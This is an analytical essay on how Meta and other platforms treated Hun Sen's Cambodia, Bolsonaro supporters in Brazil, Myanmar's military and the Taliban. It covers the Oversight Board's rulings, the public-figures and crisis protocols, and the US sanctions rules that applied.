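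On 29 June the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision and ordered it to remove the video. The Board objected, convincingly, that Meta had treated the lack of a free press as a reason to leave the threats up, which meant a ruler could make his own posts more newsworthy by closing newspapers. The Board was less convincing when it wrote that journalists would report incitement if there was enough public interest in it, because Hun Sen's government had closed most of the outlets that might have reported it. The ruling did leave Cambodians free to share the speech to condemn it, though doing so would have put them at some risk.

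The Board and Meta also disagreed about the threats of legal action. Meta said that a social media company could not tell whether a government's threat to use the courts was improper, and that such a threat alone would not break its rules. The Board replied that, in a country where the ruling party controlled the courts and used them against its opponents, the prime minister's threat of legal action was equivalent to a threat of violence. It told Meta to rely on its regional experts to recognise such cases. Meta was understandably reluctant to judge a state's legal system, but treating Cambodia's courts as ordinary courts also required a judgement, and probably the wrong one.

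Finally, the Board called on Meta to immediately suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for at least six months under the public-figures protocol. Human Rights Watch had linked several attacks on opposition members to the January speech, and in December 2022 Meta had removed another post from his page for inciting violence. The Board thought that removing a single video would do nothing to prevent further threats.

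### Cambodia's retaliation and Meta's refusal

Before Meta responded, Hun Sen closed his own Facebook account and suggested that he might block the platform throughout Cambodia, according to VOA Khmer's *Meta’s Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as ‘Failure’ to Deter Violence*. On 1 July his government announced that it would expel Facebook's representatives and end its dealings with the company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). It then barred all 22 members of the Oversight Board from the country. Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia declares Meta oversight board members ‘persona non grata’* reported that any members in Cambodia had 48 hours to leave. The Phnom Penh Post quoted a foreign ministry statement accusing the Board of trying to "obstruct the freedom of the press for the citizens of Cambodia".

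By mid-July Hun Sen was back on Facebook. His party won the election on 23 July, and he handed power to his son, Hun Manet. On 28 August Meta announced that it would not suspend him. Meta had obeyed the Board's order to remove the video, but the Board had only recommended the suspension.

*Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) gives Meta's reasons, the first being that it had designed the public-figures protocol for temporary crises, and that using it against long-standing repression could lead to an indefinite suspension. Meta had also used the Crisis Policy Protocol to assess conditions in Cambodia at the time of the speech. It considered unrest and violence, state restrictions on the media, and any significant reduction in human rights from the country's baseline, and concluded that Cambodia was not in crisis. Meta added that suspending leaders could make it harder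 for people to get information about them, and that its platforms were an important source of independent news in Cambodia. It said it had applied "appropriate account-level penalties" but did not disclose them.

The point about independent news is a good reason to keep Facebook available to Cambodians, but a poor reason to keep Hun Sen on it. Earlier Board decisions that Meta cited in support were about the public's need for a place to share information and dissent. A stronger argument would have been that suspending him might provoke the government into blocking Facebook for everyone. The UN Guiding Principles would have allowed Meta to weigh that harm, but Meta did not include it among its reasons.

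Critics suspected a commercial motive. Daron Tan of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, told VOA Khmer that many people believed Meta was protecting its business in Cambodia. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought business considerations might have played a part, but that the decision could still have been sound now that Hun Sen had left office. The timing fits their suspicion, but Meta's reading of the situation predated any retaliation, since it had already told the Board that the speech did not involve ongoing violence.

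The Cambodian government was pleased with Meta's decision. According to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*, the government said Meta, which had rejected the advice, could continue operating in the country, but it kept the ban on the Board's members, who had given the advice.

The Oversight Board still has limited power over Meta's decisions about whether to suspend accounts. In 2026 it took its first case on a permanently disabled account, as a trial extension of its mandate beyond individual posts. The extension may help users whose accounts Meta has closed, but it is less clear that it would help when Meta declines to suspend someone.

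### Whether a country without unrest can qualify

The phrase "civil unrest" describes Hun Sen's Cambodia poorly, because his government suppressed most protest before it could start. The Oversight Board relied mainly on the protocol's other phrase, "ongoing violence". It noted a report that assailants had attacked more than 30 opposition activists between 2017 and 2022, and found that the months before the election were a period of ongoing violence. In its view, violence can be ongoing even when a country seems peaceful, if leaders use the threat of state force and repeated attacks to suppress dissent in advance. It asked Meta to write this into the protocol.

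Meta also refused that because it had not designed the protocol for places where a history of state violence had led to restrictions with no foreseeable end.

Meta had a reasonable case on the protocol's wording. The protocol covers posts that incite or celebrate violent events already under way, whereas Hun Sen was threatening new ones. The Board's reading also creates a problem of fair notice. The Board found the protocol clear enough to justify suspending him, but it also observed that Meta had defined neither "ongoing violence" nor "civil unrest" and asked the company to clarify the policy's scope. Hun Sen could easily have known that his threats broke the rules, but it was harder for him to know that they could lead to a six-month suspension. In the Trump case, the Board had criticised Facebook for imposing a penalty that its rules did not provide for.

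The Board made the better argument about the protocol's purpose. Meta introduced longer suspensions because a month may not be enough when a powerful person encourages violence, and that is at least as true of a ruler who commands the police as of a politician addressing a crowd. Meta could have accepted this for future cases without applying it to Hun Sen. Its objection about indefinite suspensions is only partly convincing, because the protocol already allows repeated extensions and the Board had asked for a fixed term with a review before it ended. But the risk in Cambodia might never recede, so a workable rule would probably need a limit on extensions or a test based on the leader's own conduct.

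In *Optics and Opacity*, Tan (2023) argued that Meta had created two systems of punishment. A leader who incites violence during sudden unrest can lose his account for up to two years, while one who has done it for decades faces the ordinary penalties, under which ten or more strikes (recorded violations) bring a 30-day restriction. Tan asked whether Meta was in effect encouraging authoritarian governments to keep up their abuses for an "indeterminate period of time". He is right about how the rules work, though it's unlikely that any government represses people to qualify for a milder Facebook penalty. Meta compares a country with its own baseline, so newspaper closures count as a sharp deterioration if they happen this year but may not if they happened ten years ago.

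After a coup, on Meta's reading, the junta's leader could fall under the protocol while his soldiers were shooting at protesters, then fall outside it after they had crushed the protests. By then he would have more effective control, and people would have fewer ways to answer him.

Meta has not made its newsworthiness exception much clearer. In 2023, it said it would consider how to state more precisely that the exception does not protect content that risks harm. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, in August 2026 the company declined a later request to explain how it weighs factors such as political speech and a country's circumstances.

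### The general's video in Brazil

A week before the Cambodian ruling, the Board decided a case that was much more like the events in Washington. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had narrowly beaten President Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's election of October 2022. Bolsonaro had alleged fraud without evidence, and some of his supporters camped outside military bases to demand that the army overturn the result. Lula took office on 1 January 2023, and on 8 January Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices in Brasília.

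Five days earlier, a Facebook user had posted a video of a uniformed general urging people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The video also showed a picture of a fire in the square where those buildings stand, overlaid with the text "Come to Brasília! Let's Storm it! Let's besiege the three powers." Four users reported the video seven times on 3 and 4 January. Seven moderators, all fluent in Portuguese, reviewed it, and each found no violation. None passed it to a specialist. Meta removed it on 20 January, 12 days after the riot, and only because the Board had shortlisted the case.

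Meta had a rule that applied in Brazil, and it had warning of trouble. It banned calls to force entry into high-risk buildings in any place it had designated a "Temporary High-Risk Location", and it had designated all of Brazil on 1 September 2022. It had also declared the unrest after the election a crisis under the Crisis Policy Protocol. It could tell who had won, because Brazil's electoral court had confirmed Lula's victory on 12 December and international observers had found no substantial evidence of fraud. But Meta's election operations centre, which brought specialists together to watch for problems in real time, had last run in November.

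Meta suggested that the moderators might have misread the call to action as neutral comment, been confused by repeated updates to their instructions, or missed the violation in the video. The Oversight Board found that misreading the call or missing the violation indicated careless review. The Board also learned that Meta had no general measure of whether its election work succeeded, and no data on how common claims of electoral fraud were on its platforms. That makes it hard to know how many similar videos Meta missed, although civil society groups told the Board that such content was widespread.

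Facebook had acted much faster on Trump's posts, but those came from a sitting president during a riot. The Brazilian video had about 18,000 plays and came from an ordinary user, so it depended on routine review. Most calls to join a coup will probably reach a company the same way, and Meta's rules for public figures apply only when the person posting is a public figure.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta develop and publish measures of its election work. Meta's *Video of Brazilian General's Speech* (2023) lists this as a recommendation it would implement fully, but the company promised only to assess whether it could combine its existing data into a set of core measures. Enforcement during crises remained a problem. In a 2026 case about deceptive content from the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, the Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* found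 that Meta had activated the Crisis Policy Protocol and assigned extra resources, but had investigated the accounts behind the offending page only after the Board asked about them.

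## Facebook's ban on Myanmar's military

Facebook banned General Min Aung Hlaing two and a half years before he led Myanmar's 2021 coup. In the ten months after the coup, it extended the ban to the whole military, then military-controlled state media, and finally the military's companies. The Trump and Hun Sen cases concerned particular posts, but in Myanmar Facebook came to rely on a status-based rule, which excludes people or organizations because of who they are. It was still enforcing that rule after the general became president in 2026.

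### What Facebook had done before the coup

In 2017 Myanmar's military, which calls itself the Tatmadaw, launched a campaign that killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. According to the Deccan Herald, members of the military had for years been the main operators of a Facebook campaign that depicted the Rohingya as illegal foreigners. In August 2018 UN investigators reported that the army had carried out mass killings and gang rapes with "genocidal intent". Facebook banned the army chief within hours. Firstpost's *Facebook bans Myanmar army chief* reported that the company had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, and that it allowed no appeal.

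Facebook (2018) banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing, then commander-in-chief, and the military's Myawady television network. It cited the UN mission's evidence that many of them had committed or enabled serious abuses, and admitted it had been "too slow to act". It did not name a content rule that they had broken, and it can't have banned all 20 for their posts, because it could not find accounts for some of them.

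On the same day, Facebook removed 46 pages and 12 accounts under a conduct-based rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. These had posed as independent news and opinion pages while promoting the military's messages. In October it removed another 13 pages, which posed as entertainment and beauty pages and had about 1.35 million followers. In December it removed 425 more, including "We Love Myanmar" and "Let's Laugh Casually". By the end of 2020 it had taken down at least six of these covert military networks.

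The rest of the military could still use Facebook openly. In 2020 it registered two new accounts, and *FACEBOOK DISCRIMINATION?* (Shan Herald Agency for News) reports that a military representative said there had been no prior agreement with Facebook. One of the military's new pages was the Tatmadaw True News Information Team. *Beyond the coup in Myanmar* (Domino, 2021) describes how the military used its pages to allege fraud in the November 2020 election, the claim it later gave as its reason for taking power. After the coup, the military's official page carried one of Min Aung Hlaing's first statements. Banning him personally had achieved little, since the military could open a new page and publish his statements there.

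### From reduced reach to a full ban

Facebook announced its first large set of measures on 11 February, in a statement that it updated throughout the year. Facebook (2021) took these steps, among others:

- It sharply reduced the reach of military pages that kept spreading misinformation, and stopped recommending them to users.
- It indefinitely suspended Myanmar government agencies' use of the channel through which authorities normally ask it to remove content.
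- It began removing claims of widespread fraud or foreign interference in the November election.
- It reduced the reach of posts that explicitly praised or supported the coup.
- It gave extra protection to journalists, activists and "deposed political leaders", and helped people who feared arrest to secure their accounts.

Facebook addressed the question of whose orders to obey most directly when it closed its channel for routine government requests. It stopped taking these requests from the agencies that the junta now ran, but did not offer the channel to the people the junta had ousted. In that respect, the decision resembled Google's locking of the Afghan mailboxes, though the stakes were lower for Facebook's channel.

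The rule on election fraud went further, because Facebook deleted posts in Myanmar that claimed fraud, whereas a month earlier in the United States it had labeled posts that attacked the result. Deleting the claim meant rejecting the junta's justification for holding power. Facebook did not say whose finding it relied on. It could have cited the national election commission, which had rejected the allegation, according to DW's *Facebook bans all Myanmar military accounts* (2021).

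On 21 February, the day after police killed two protesters, Facebook deleted the True News page for repeatedly breaking its rules against inciting violence and coordinating harm, according to Reuters' *Facebook takes down main page of Myanmar military* (2021). Facebook disabled two pages of the state broadcaster, MRTV, on the same grounds and reduced the reach of at least 23 other military pages and profiles. It was still acting in response to what the pages had posted.

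Three days later Facebook banned the remaining military and "military-controlled state and media entities" from Facebook and Instagram, whatever they posted. It also stopped military-linked companies from advertising. The bans would last "indefinitely".

On 14 April, Facebook added a rule for ordinary users. It would now remove praise or support for violence by the security forces or by protesters, as well as praise for the military's arrests of civilians. Facebook treated both sides' violence alike, but it did not treat the junta's arrests as ordinary policing. It may simply have thought the arrests abusive, but that is hard to separate from the view that the junta had no right to order them.

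On 7 December, Facebook said it would remove the pages, groups and accounts of military-controlled businesses. Mark Farmaner of Burma Campaign UK, an advocacy group, had asked for this in February. Facebook's justification was that these businesses helped to fund the military's violence, not that their posts incited it. The policy resembled government sanctions more than content moderation, since it applied even to harmless pages, such as a phone company's advertisements for data plans.

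### The four reasons

When it announced the full ban in February, Facebook gave four "guiding factors". Some of them would apply to a dangerous army under any government:

- *The military's record of severe abuses, and the clear risk of more violence now that it was "operating unchecked".* This is a judgement about danger. The coup comes into it because it removed the civilians who might have restrained the army, but an army that an elected president had let loose could be just as dangerous.
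- *Its history of breaking Facebook's rules.* This depends only on what the military had done on the platform, most of it while an elected government was in office.
- *Its continuing violations since 1 February, including incitement and attempts to rebuild the covert networks.* Again this is about conduct. The coup only supplies the date from which Facebook counted.
- *The coup "greatly increases the danger" of all this behaviour and makes it likelier that online threats will lead to physical harm.* Here the coup itself is a reason, but only because it made a dangerous organisation more powerful. Facebook could have said the same if the generals had gained those powers legally.

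So Facebook could have given all four reasons without taking a view on whether the coup was legitimate. Zuckerberg had been much less guarded in January, when he wrote of an insurrection against a "democratically elected government". Journalists still saw the ban as a political choice. The report in the Deccan Herald said it left "little question" that Facebook was siding with the pro-democracy movement. That fairly describes the measures as a whole, because Facebook had already removed the military's fraud claims and stopped taking its agencies' requests, but it describes the reasons for the ban less accurately.

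Because Facebook based its ban on the danger the military posed, it did not have to wait for an international body to decide who governed Myanmar, and none ever did. It also did not need a sanctions list that covered the whole army, though it relied on sanctions law when the Taliban took Kabul that August. But a ban based on danger should end when the danger does, and Facebook never explained how it would judge when that had happened.

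### Which ministries and companies the ban covered

After the coup the junta controlled Myanmar's ministries, so a ban on every state body under military control would have removed almost the entire government from Facebook. Facebook exempted ministries and agencies "engaged in the provision of essential public services", and named the health and education ministries as examples. The exemption meant that parents could still find school notices on the platform.

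Facebook separated parts of the government by what they did for the public rather than by who commanded them, which seems the right test. It also gave Facebook a reason to treat the information ministry differently, since that ministry runs MRTV. But a health ministry can publish propaganda too, and Facebook did not explain what would happen if one did. Presumably its ordinary content rules would apply, but Facebook had taken three weeks to remove the military's main page under those rules.

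To apply the ban to companies, Facebook needed a list of those the military owned. The military's businesses range from breweries to phone networks, and Facebook acknowledged that it is "not always possible to definitively determine" what the military owns. It therefore used a 2019 report on the military's economic interests by the same UN Fact-Finding Mission whose evidence it had cited in 2018. The report suited the purpose well because independent investigators had written it before the coup and had specifically examined the military's finances. Its age was a weakness, since a military company can change its name or move its business to a new firm.

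### The criticism that Facebook acted too late

Jenny Domino, then a legal adviser at the International Commission of Jurists, thought the ban was justified but should have come much earlier. She pointed out that the military had a record of abuses and of breaking Facebook's rules long before the coup, and that the continuing violations and increased danger were already present in the first week after it. In her view, none of the reasons Facebook listed explains why it waited until 24 February. By then the junta had blocked Facebook in Myanmar, so the ban would do less good.

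She also compared Myanmar with Washington, where Facebook had suspended Trump within a day. The violence at the Capitol was much less severe than what military-linked accounts had called for and helped bring about in Myanmar, and the generals had actually overthrown an elected government.

The best reply on timing is that Facebook's reasons for a ban grew stronger after the coup. Police shot protesters between the first measures and the full ban, and Facebook said that events since the coup, "including deadly violence", had made the ban necessary. Domino herself wrote that international law requires the least intrusive restriction that will work. Facebook reduced the military's reach, then deleted its main page, then banned it altogether, which looks a lot like an attempt to follow that rule. Banning an army and its media also takes more preparation than suspending one man, especially if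 hospitals and schools are to stay online.

This reply is reasonably convincing for the three weeks in February. It is much weaker for 2020, where Domino's criticism is strongest, because Facebook let the military open new accounts after the UN had published its findings and several covert networks had been exposed. She slightly overstates her case in writing that Facebook did not attribute the 2018 ban to the UN report, since Facebook cited the report as evidence, but she is right that it named none of its own rules. Without a stated rule, nobody could tell why Facebook considered 20 people and organisations too dangerous but not the army they belonged to. Domino also noted that civilian officials kept their accounts even though the UN mission had found them spreading hate speech.

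The ban still mattered after the junta blocked Facebook. Domino conceded that many people in Myanmar kept reaching the site through virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from. Human Rights Myanmar found the block still in place five years after the coup. But the group's study of 50 Myanmar media outlets on Facebook counted 2.4 billion monthly views in 2026, down from 4.7 billion before the coup, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar junta’s digital crackdown cut independent news access by nearly half*. Some of those viewers were probably abroad, but the ban still cut the military off from a very large audience.

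Facebook's decision may even have been easier because Myanmar's junta had already tried to block the platform, a step Hun Sen could still threaten to take in Cambodia. Facebook could also enforce its ban from abroad, whereas the phone company Telenor needed a licence from the junta and had staff in Myanmar whom the junta could target.

A more serious limitation was that the ban did not appear to affect officers' personal accounts or the closed chat groups popular among soldiers. The military had used its pages mainly to justify the coup to its lower ranks, according to the Deccan Herald. It could still reach them through those groups after losing its official pages.

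### The other platforms and the junta's opponents

YouTube and TikTok also removed some military material after the coup. Domino wrote that TikTok had acted against soldiers' violent content and YouTube against video channels, but both had been vague about their decisions. Neither seems to have banned the military as an institution. Justice For Myanmar, which campaigns against the junta, reported in *Twitch, Facebook, YouTube and MediaFire removed Myanmar junta propaganda accounts* (2025) that by December 2025 YouTube had removed an account belonging to the junta's information ministry but refused to remove that of MITV, the ministry's English-language channel. X had not acted on the accounts the group had reported to it. TikTok removed MWD, a military broadcaster, before the election that began that month.

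In Myanmar, a general could lose his Facebook page and keep broadcasting on YouTube, whereas in January 2021 three platforms acted against Trump within a week. The difference suggests that American public attention was a major reason the platforms agreed about Trump.

Facebook kept updating its running statement on Myanmar until December but never mentioned the rival National Unity Government in it. It had promised to protect deposed leaders' accounts, and its ban on the military did not apply to them. But it never announced that it recognised them as the government or that they could use the removal channel it had closed to the junta's agencies. The April rule applied to their supporters who praised attacks on soldiers, as it did to anyone else.

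Facebook was stricter with some of the armed groups fighting in Myanmar. In 2019, it had banned the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, and several of its allies. According to The Verge Today's *Facebook myanmar military coup ban arakan army resistance*, the elected government of the time had classified such groups as terrorists. After the coup, neither the junta nor the ousted government still classified the Arakan Army that way, yet Facebook kept it off the platform. Facebook may have had good reasons, since an armed group can be dangerous whether or not a government lists it. But if the ban was based on the government's classification, that reason no longer applied.

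### The ban after the 2025–26 election

The military held an election in stages in December 2025 and January 2026. Myanmar's constitution bars the president from commanding the military, so Min Aung Hlaing gave up his command and became president on 3 April 2026, according to Steptoe's *Myanmar normalization without stabilization*. He passed the command to a close ally, General Ye Win Oo, and was now, at least on paper, a civilian head of state.

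On 21 April he launched a new Facebook page titled "Head of State", and Meta removed it within hours, according to a local news agency cited by the Euro-Burma Office (2026). The 2018 ban named him personally, so Meta could apply it without deciding whether his election was genuine or whether he still counted as part of the military. A ban that covered only "the junta" would have been harder to apply to him.

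Meta also kept enforcing the wider ban. The largest removals involved Mytel, a phone network that is part of a military conglomerate. In January, Justice For Myanmar announced that Facebook had taken down more than 1,000 pages, groups and accounts linked to Mytel, according to Internet in Myanmar's *Facebook Removes Over 1,000 Myanmar Military-Linked Mytel Accounts* (2026). Later that month the group reported the removal of 270 military-linked pages and profiles, most of which sold Mytel products or services, according to Internet in Myanmar's *Facebook Removes 270 Myanmar Military-Linked Accounts for Policy Violations* (2026). After the election Meta removed another 109 pages, profiles and groups. Burma News International's *Meta removes Myanmar military accounts following advocacy report* included the group's statement that Meta removed them under the 2021 ban.

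These numbers show that the ban was still in force but had large gaps in enforcement. Military businesses keep coming back, sometimes under different names. MITV had a Facebook page until December 2025, nearly five years after Facebook banned state media under military control. In several of these cases Meta acted after Justice For Myanmar had reported the accounts, so enforcement appears to depend heavily on a small advocacy group continuing to look for violations.

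Meta has never publicly stated a condition for ending the ban. In 2021 it said only that the ban was indefinite. Meta (2023) restated the ban and described it as "in line with" international sanctions, but did not promise to lift it if governments lifted their sanctions. After the Oversight Board's ruling on Trump, Facebook replaced his indefinite suspension with a fixed term and a test of public safety. It set no term or test for the military's ban, and it did not refer that ban to the Board.

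An army with this record has a much weaker case for a fixed-term ban than a politician does. Still, Meta may eventually need a test for lifting the ban, particularly if ASEAN restores Myanmar's full representation and other governments begin to treat Min Aung Hlaing as an ordinary president. The four reasons from 2021 provide only part of that test. The military can't undo its past abuses or violations, so on those grounds the ban would be permanent. It could stop building covert networks and inciting violence, and Meta could check whether it had. It is harder to check from outside whether anyone in Myanmar can now restrain the army, and moving its former commander into the presidency is not much evidence that anyone can.

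## The platforms and the Taliban

Facebook banned Myanmar's military on grounds it chose itself. When the Taliban took Kabul six months later, Facebook cited US law for its ban on the group. A group under American sanctions now governed about 40 million people, and the state it ran relied on American companies to communicate with citizens and run its ministries.

The republic that the Taliban overthrew had used Facebook much as small businesses do. Afghans are spread over difficult and often dangerous country, and many of them reached the internet through social media. As Anderson and Rozenshtein discuss, a ministry could open a page and answer private messages there instead of building a website. After the republic collapsed, the pages still had their followers, but it was unclear who could now post as, for example, the ministry of health.

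According to The New Republic, the first reports conflicted. In some, Facebook and Twitter were letting Taliban representatives use official government accounts, while in others Facebook had banned the group and YouTube still allowed its content. Within days the companies had settled on two different approaches.

### Two rules for the same movement

Facebook and YouTube applied a status-based rule. Facebook had long barred the Taliban under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which it had also used against Trump in January. The Hill's *Facebook says it will keep ban on Taliban content* reported that Facebook would keep banning accounts that represented, praised or supported the group, and that YouTube was committing to a similar ban. The rule barred a Taliban official's warning about contaminated water as well as a call to violence.

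Twitter let Taliban accounts stay as long as they did not use the platform to incite violence, and it did not treat being on a US sanctions list as a reason for removal. It had taken the same position during the first Trump administration, when Washington designated Iranian agencies as terrorist entities and Twitter declined to remove their accounts.

According to Anderson, Twitter's rule also excluded anyone actively engaged in violence. Read strictly, it would have excluded the Taliban, who had just fought their way into the capital, but Twitter seems to have looked mainly at what the accounts posted.

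At his first public press conference, on 17 August, the Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, accused Facebook of stifling free speech. According to The Intercept (2021), a reporter reminded him that he was sitting in the chair of Dawa Khan Meenapal, a government spokesman whom Taliban gunmen had just assassinated. Mujahid was a poor advocate for free speech, but Facebook's ban on the Taliban also affected Afghans who needed to know their new rulers' orders.

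Neither Twitter's decision to allow the Taliban nor Facebook's ban on them had worked well before the takeover. The Toda Peace Institute (2023) found, using evidence from both platforms, that the Taliban had used violent content on social media to demoralise the army and discourage resistance, which contributed to their victory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Taliban and social media* reported that the Taliban often evaded the bans. Facebook's ban therefore probably hindered the Taliban's ministries more than their propagandists, who could open new accounts, because the ministries needed pages that people could find and trust.

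A conduct-based rule is much harder to apply than a ban on known accounts, because somebody has to judge the posts. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, pointed out that even a well-trained algorithm might not distinguish a terrorist group's propaganda video from a news report about it.

### What US law required

Facebook's spokesperson defended the ban by saying that the Taliban was sanctioned as a terrorist organisation under US law. That is correct, but it does not settle what the sanctions require of a social media company.

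The United States keeps two main terrorism lists, and the Afghan Taliban are on only one. They are a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, a status that exists under presidential orders. It freezes a group's US assets and bars Americans from working with it (Culliford, 2021). They are not a Foreign Terrorist Organization, a status created by Congress. The Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani Network, a powerful faction within the Afghan movement, do have that status. The difference matters because it is a crime to knowingly give a Foreign Terrorist Organization "material support", which includes services. A case against a platform for hosting the Afghan Taliban would therefore have to rest mainly on the sanctions rules.

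Those rules draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Berman Amendment to that act stops the president from using it to regulate the exchange of information. Anderson thinks there is probably a strong argument that this exemption covers ordinary social media accounts. Twitter never explicitly said it was relying on the amendment, but he considers this the best way to reconcile its position with the law.

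The Treasury disagrees, arguing that its terrorism sanctions also carry out UN sanctions under a different law, the UN Participation Act, which has no exemption for information. The commentary in *§594.207 Exempt transactions* gives this as the reason the terrorism regulations lack the usual exemptions for informational materials, travel and personal communications. A rule from another American sanctions programme, reproduced on FindLaw, explicitly denies its exemptions to anyone blocked under the UN Participation Act.

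This argument depends on UN sanctions. The Security Council has a sanctions regime specifically for the Taliban, and the Treasury relies on it, although ITIF wrote that the Taliban were not on any UN list.

The Treasury has not pressed its view hard. Anderson says it never brought serious enforcement action against Twitter, which openly hosted sanctioned groups for years. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in 2021 that his organisation had asked Facebook for years which law required it to remove such groups and had never received a specific answer. Faiza Patel and Mary Pat Dwyer of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, called the supposed requirement a "distracting fiction".

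The critics are right that nobody has identified a law ordering Facebook to ban the Taliban. But "fiction" is a little strong, because a cautious company could reasonably worry about the Treasury's reading of the law even if it expected to win in court. Facebook's legal case is much weaker for the part of its policy that covers ordinary users. Sanctions restrict dealings with the Taliban, and it's hard to see how an Afghan shopkeeper who praises them on his own page is dealing with them.

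Facebook's own policy on dangerous organisations was another reason for the ban. On 18 August its policy chief, Monika Bickert, said that if the United States dropped its sanctions, Facebook would still have to check whether the Taliban broke that policy. The ban might therefore have continued even if the law Facebook cited for it no longer applied.

#### The licence of February 2022

The US government soon found its sanctions too broad for a country whose government was under them. On 25 February 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued General License 20, a standing permission that anyone can use without applying. According to OFAC's *Afghanistan-Related Sanctions*, it allows dealings with all of Afghanistan's governing ministries, including those for finance, education, public health and the interior. It also covers state-owned companies, telecommunications and the import and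 export of "any information or informational materials".

OFAC also says that a ministry does not generally become off-limits because a sanctioned person runs it, and that this person can even sign a contract on the ministry's behalf. The licence still forbids most payments to the Taliban, other than taxes, fees and the like, and supplying them with luxury goods, which do not include phones and computers.

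After February 2022, a platform had little reason to think that sanctions prevented it from hosting a health ministry's page. It was less clear whether it could host Mujahid's personal account, because the licence covers governing institutions and allows only "incidental contact" with the Taliban as a movement. The Treasury had in effect separated the institutions of the Afghan state from the group that ran them, and Facebook could have used that distinction in its own rules.

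### The exceptions Facebook did not announce

Facebook had in fact been making distinctions of this kind since August 2021, but it had not told anyone. In November of that year The Intercept published details from internal memos:

- For 12 days in August, government figures could call the Taliban the "official gov of Afghanistan" without risking deletion or suspension.
- From late August to 3 September, users could share the Taliban's public statements without having to condemn them or discuss them neutrally.
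- At the end of September, Facebook allowed content from the interior ministry, citing "important information about new traffic regulations". The exception was not limited to traffic.
- At the same time it allowed two specific health ministry posts, because they had information about Covid-19.

The interior ministry's exception lasted about a month. Facebook deleted the pages of the interior, finance and public works ministries at the end of October. The health ministry had not posted on its page since 2 October.

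Facebook's choice of ministries is hard to explain. It made an exception for the interior ministry, which commands the police and whose new minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, led the Haqqani Network, the one part of the movement that was also a Foreign Terrorist Organization. It made none for the ministries of agriculture, commerce, finance or justice, although the UN described the country as close to a humanitarian catastrophe. Ashley Jackson, who co-directs the Centre for the Study of Armed Groups, asked why Facebook had not exempted the education ministry or others that provide essential services. Facebook had exempted such ministries in Myanmar seven months earlier, and had announced it publicly.

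The exceptions also undermined the legal defence. If US law prohibited Facebook from hosting the Taliban, it also prohibited traffic notices from a Taliban ministry. Facebook's spokesperson, Sally Aldous, did not respond when The Intercept asked about this. Facebook most likely treated the law as a risk to manage. Anderson thinks that a few isolated exceptions exposed a company to little danger, and that somebody at the platforms had weighed the public interest and decided to allow particular content.

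That is a defensible way to make decisions in an emergency, but Facebook should have published the results. An Afghan official who wanted to announce a vaccination campaign could not have known that an exception was possible or how to ask for one. Jane Esberg of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told The Intercept that outsiders needed to understand what counted as information the Afghan public had to see. The Oversight Board later suggested a less all-or-nothing approach, which *Platforms, Sanctions, and Unrecognized Regimes* (Anderson, 2025) tries to turn into a rule.

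#### Whether Facebook decided who governed

In August, Facebook said that it "does not make decisions about the recognized government in any particular country" and that it respected the authority of the international community on the matter. Aldous said the same in November, after the exceptions had ended.

Taken literally, this gave Facebook no guidance, because the international community had not decided who governed Afghanistan. Fortune (2021) reported on 21 August that even US recognition of the Taliban was uncertain, and that the Biden administration could offer them sanctions relief if they broke with al-Qaeda and protected women's rights. In practice Facebook was following a US sanctions list, which did not establish who governed Afghanistan either.

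The 12-day exception was probably Facebook's most neutral decision, though it may look like the clearest breach of its stated neutrality. While it lasted, officials could say who they thought governed, but before and after it they risked having a post removed or losing an account for describing the Taliban as the government. That restriction favoured one side of a dispute about recognition, even if Facebook only meant to stop people from supporting terrorists. Facebook never explained why the exception ended when it did.

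When Facebook removed ministry pages, it similarly stopped the Taliban from speaking as the government on the country's most important platform, without having to say that they were not the government. It could have avoided taking sides by treating each page according to its function, as it did in Myanmar.

### The WhatsApp hotline

The harm from the ban was clearest in the first days. The Taliban set up a WhatsApp number for civilians in Kabul to report violence, looting and other problems, and Facebook shut it down. Some foreign policy hardliners approved. Masuda Sultan, co-founder of the charity Women for Afghan Women, had already used the hotline when her organisation's Kabul office was occupied. The police had abandoned their posts, and she said there was "no one else to call".

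A police number is a basic public service, but Facebook had reason to be wary of this one. A hotline run by an armed group can collect the names and phone numbers of frightened people, and some of the people they complain about may be the group's enemies. Facebook does not appear to have made this argument. It closed the line under a rule about the Taliban's status, so it did not have to weigh the danger to callers against the danger of leaving them with nobody to call.

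### State media and the head of an aid group

Facebook, by then called Meta, became stricter in some respects after the Treasury had loosened its rules. The Intercept's *Facebook Anti-Terror Policy Lands Head of Afghan Red Crescent Society on Censorship* (2022) revealed in May that the company had added Matiul Haq Khalis to its blacklist. Khalis, a former Taliban negotiator, now ran one of the country's most important aid organisations. His past may have justified the listing under Meta's policy, but the listing also limited what users could say about the head of an organisation that was distributing food.

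In July 2022 Meta removed the pages of Radio Television Afghanistan, the state broadcaster, and the Bakhtar News Agency, again citing US law. Both had existed for decades before the Taliban took them over. The law was a weak reason for the removals, because General License 20 had been in force for nearly five months and covered state-controlled enterprises and the exchange of information.

Meta could have decided on better grounds by asking, as it had about Myanmar's military, whether the outlets made a dangerous organisation more harmful. That would have required evidence about what they broadcast, and would have let Meta treat them differently from, say, a weather service. Citing the sanctions was quicker, but it gave the outlets no way to get their pages back by changing what they published.

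### Why Google could lock the government's email

Google's reported lock on the Afghan government mailboxes concerned private records rather than public speech. Reuters also found that the foreign ministry and the presidency were among a handful of bodies using Microsoft's email, but could not establish what, if anything, Microsoft had done.

Google could do this because it ran the service from outside Afghanistan. The Taliban held the ministry buildings, but they had no control over the servers that stored the email or the engineers who could open it.

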